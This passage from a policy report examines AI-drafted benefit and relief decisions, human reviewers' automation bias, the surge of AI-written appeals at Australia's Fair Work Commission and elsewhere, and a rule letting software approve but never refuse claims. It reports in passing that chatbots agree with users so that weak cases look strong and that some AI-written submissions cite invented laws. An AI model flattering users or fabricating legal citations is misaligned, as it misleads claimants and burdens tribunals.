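Nevada relies on its referees to catch the software's mistakes, so the accuracy of its decisions depends on how many they catch. Suppose the software drafts 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. Catching 80 of those mistakes would leave 20 wrong decisions, and catching 30 would leave 70. If the same referees would have made 40 mistakes without the software, it improves accuracy only if they catch more than 60 of its 100.

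Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, expects referees to catch too few errors. In The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, he cites research on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. He adds that a referee who often rejects the drafts would slow down a process that management designed for speed. Citing lawsuits against American health insurers, he says doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused. That is too little time to read a medical file, so a human signature can mean almost nothing. But a referee who has just held a hearing and has up to 30 minutes to review the draft is in a much better position.

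South Africa's appeal tribunal could see only the original record, and it overturned a far smaller share of the refusals it reviewed than California's appeals board, which hears claimants and accepts new evidence. The two programmes differ too much for a precise comparison, and better first decisions could explain a low rate. Still, the contrast suggests that reviewers correct far more refusals when they have evidence beyond the original record.

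Reviewers' performance matters in the food-aid simulation too. When Chohlas-Wood lowered the chance that a reviewer fixes a correctly flagged error from 80% to 60%, the combined method brought 24 places below the limit instead of 26. Its results worsened more when reviewers failed to act on good flags than when the AI missed errors. Flagged cases get no further search in the simulation, so when a reviewer dismisses a correct flag, the case loses its best chance of correction.

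An agency can use its own cases to check how well reviewers correct draft decisions. The simplest measure is the share of drafts that reviewers change. If tests found 10% of drafts wrong and reviewers change only 3%, at least 7% of the signed decisions are probably wrong. A stricter test is to mix drafts with known mistakes into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch. The agency could also have a second referee decide a random sample of cases without seeing the drafts, to show how much the drafts influence the results.

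### Appeals written with AI

Claimants use the same technology, which changes how many appeals reach a reviewer and what they look like. The most detailed evidence is from Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes over dismissal and working conditions. The Commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026) reports 44,039 new cases in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole of the previous year, which had been a record. The Commission's workload was on course to rise by more than 70% in three years.

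Justice Adam Hatcher, president of the Fair Work Commission, believes AI is the main cause of the rise in filings. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* quotes him calling this "the only reasonable inference", and Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that changes in the labour market do not explain the rise. This is still an inference, but AI use is common. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims with new Guidance note* (2026) reports that about 40% of applicants surveyed for the Commission had used AI, and that Commission members noticed it in 50% to 75% of cases in the six months to March 2026.

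According to the law firm's summary of the Commission's research, AI adds cases in three ways. Chatbots direct people who cannot claim unfair dismissal towards another type of claim, remove effort that used to put some people off, and tend to agree with the user, which makes weak cases look strong. The research also found that AI can improve access to justice. McNamara (2026), in *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?*, reports that a man without a lawyer used AI to help build a winning case.

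British complaint bodies report similar pressure, but the evidence is weaker. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen of them and found a broad rise over three years. None seems to have formally analysed how much of the rise AI caused, and nobody knows whether complaints written with AI succeed more or less often. In a small sample at the Financial Ombudsman Service, up to a third of replies to initial assessments appeared to rely heavily on AI. Harris describes clearer submissions from people who struggle with writing, and also long ones with invented laws. Some came from paid representatives, who in the most extreme cases sent more than 200 pages in answer to a six-page provisional decision.

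Benefit appeals are a closer comparison to relief appeals. British claimants lodged 45,000 social security appeals between January and March 2026, 32% more than a year earlier, while the tribunal dealt with 28,000, 6% fewer. Claimants won 60% of hearings, compared with 59% the year before, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026). A surge of hopeless AI-written appeals should lower that rate, but the effect may not show yet because, with waits of eight months, most cases decided in early 2026 date from 2025 or earlier. AI is also only one possible cause of the backlog. IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (2026) finds that backlogs in administrative appeals began to grow rapidly in 2021, before chatbots were in common use.

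In a relief programme, more appeals could help eligible people. If AI help doubled the appeal rate in the million-claim example from 20% to 40%, the number of eligible people who never appeal would fall from 48,000 to 36,000, but the queue and the delay would also double. Those who appeal least today might gain most. Rosenbaum points to American evidence that AI may be especially useful to complainants with limited English, and language may be one reason some of FEMA's applicants did not appeal.

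Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required people who use generative AI in a document to disclose it and to check that the contents are correct. They may not use one AI tool to verify another's output. If they do not comply, the Commission can give the document less weight, order costs or dismiss the case. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada, which hears benefit appeals, also holds claimants responsible for the accuracy of what they submit.

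These rules suit legal arguments better than relief claims. A family that has lost its home may not be able to check a legal citation, and should not lose its appeal because a chatbot invented one. Most relief appeals depend on a fact, such as the date a job ended. If a short form asked which record is wrong, what the correct information is and what proof the claimant has, the quality of the appeal letter would be almost irrelevant.

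The Commission is also trying to settle cases earlier. In a pilot, staff contact the parties within 14 days, often before the employer has replied, and hold a conference only if needed. The Commission says many cases end quickly this way. The equivalent for a relief agency would be a phone call about the one fact in dispute. The call would also show whether the claimant understands and stands by what the chatbot wrote.

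### Software may grant, but only a person may refuse

When someone appeals, software could be allowed to approve the claim but never to uphold a refusal, so every case it did not approve would go to a person. Nowak's AllotNet has a similar restriction for ranking households. This rule would use software's speed and limit the harm from errors that two programs share. If the second program read the same old payroll file and repeated the first one's mistake, the case would still go to a human reviewer.

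In the million-claim example, suppose the software approves 70% of the 12,000 eligible appellants and mistakenly approves 2% of the 76,000 ineligible ones. It pays 8,400 eligible people almost at once, along with 1,520 who do not qualify. Reviewers still have about 78,000 cases and need 43 working days instead of 49. The rule therefore helps the people the software approves much more than it shortens the queue, because most appellants are ineligible and only a person can refuse them.

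About 85% of the approvals in this example are valid, well above the 64% threshold in the earlier comparison of paying with withholding. But fraud can change the result quickly, because once criminals learn what the software accepts, they can use AI to write the supporting letters too. If they file 20,000 false appeals and the software accepts half, the share of valid approvals falls to 42%, and paying becomes worse than waiting even if each dollar delayed does a full dollar of harm. The other 10,000 false appeals would bring the reviewers' queue back to about 88,000.

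The agency can reduce this risk by limiting the evidence the software may rely on. A letter from the claimant should not be enough for automatic approval, but a newer payroll file or confirmation from the employer would be much harder to forge. Brazil's repeated database checks approved people on that kind of evidence. California's experience suggests that the agency should also confirm the claimant's identity first and pay for the current week or month without a large backdated sum. Staff could check one in 20 of the software's approvals, which in the example would be about 500 cases and 165 hours of work. The agency could suspend automatic approval if too many proved wrong.

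These limits exclude people like Mtshali, who would need a reviewer to listen to an explanation. The rule makes reviewers' work harder because, after the software has approved the clearest cases, only 3,600 of the remaining 78,000 appellants are eligible, or about one in 22. A reviewer who refuses 21 people for every one she approves may start to expect each appeal to fail, and a draft refusal attached to the file would strengthen that expectation. The agency should therefore give her the evidence without a recommendation, and occasionally add an appeal it knows to be valid to check that she still approves it.
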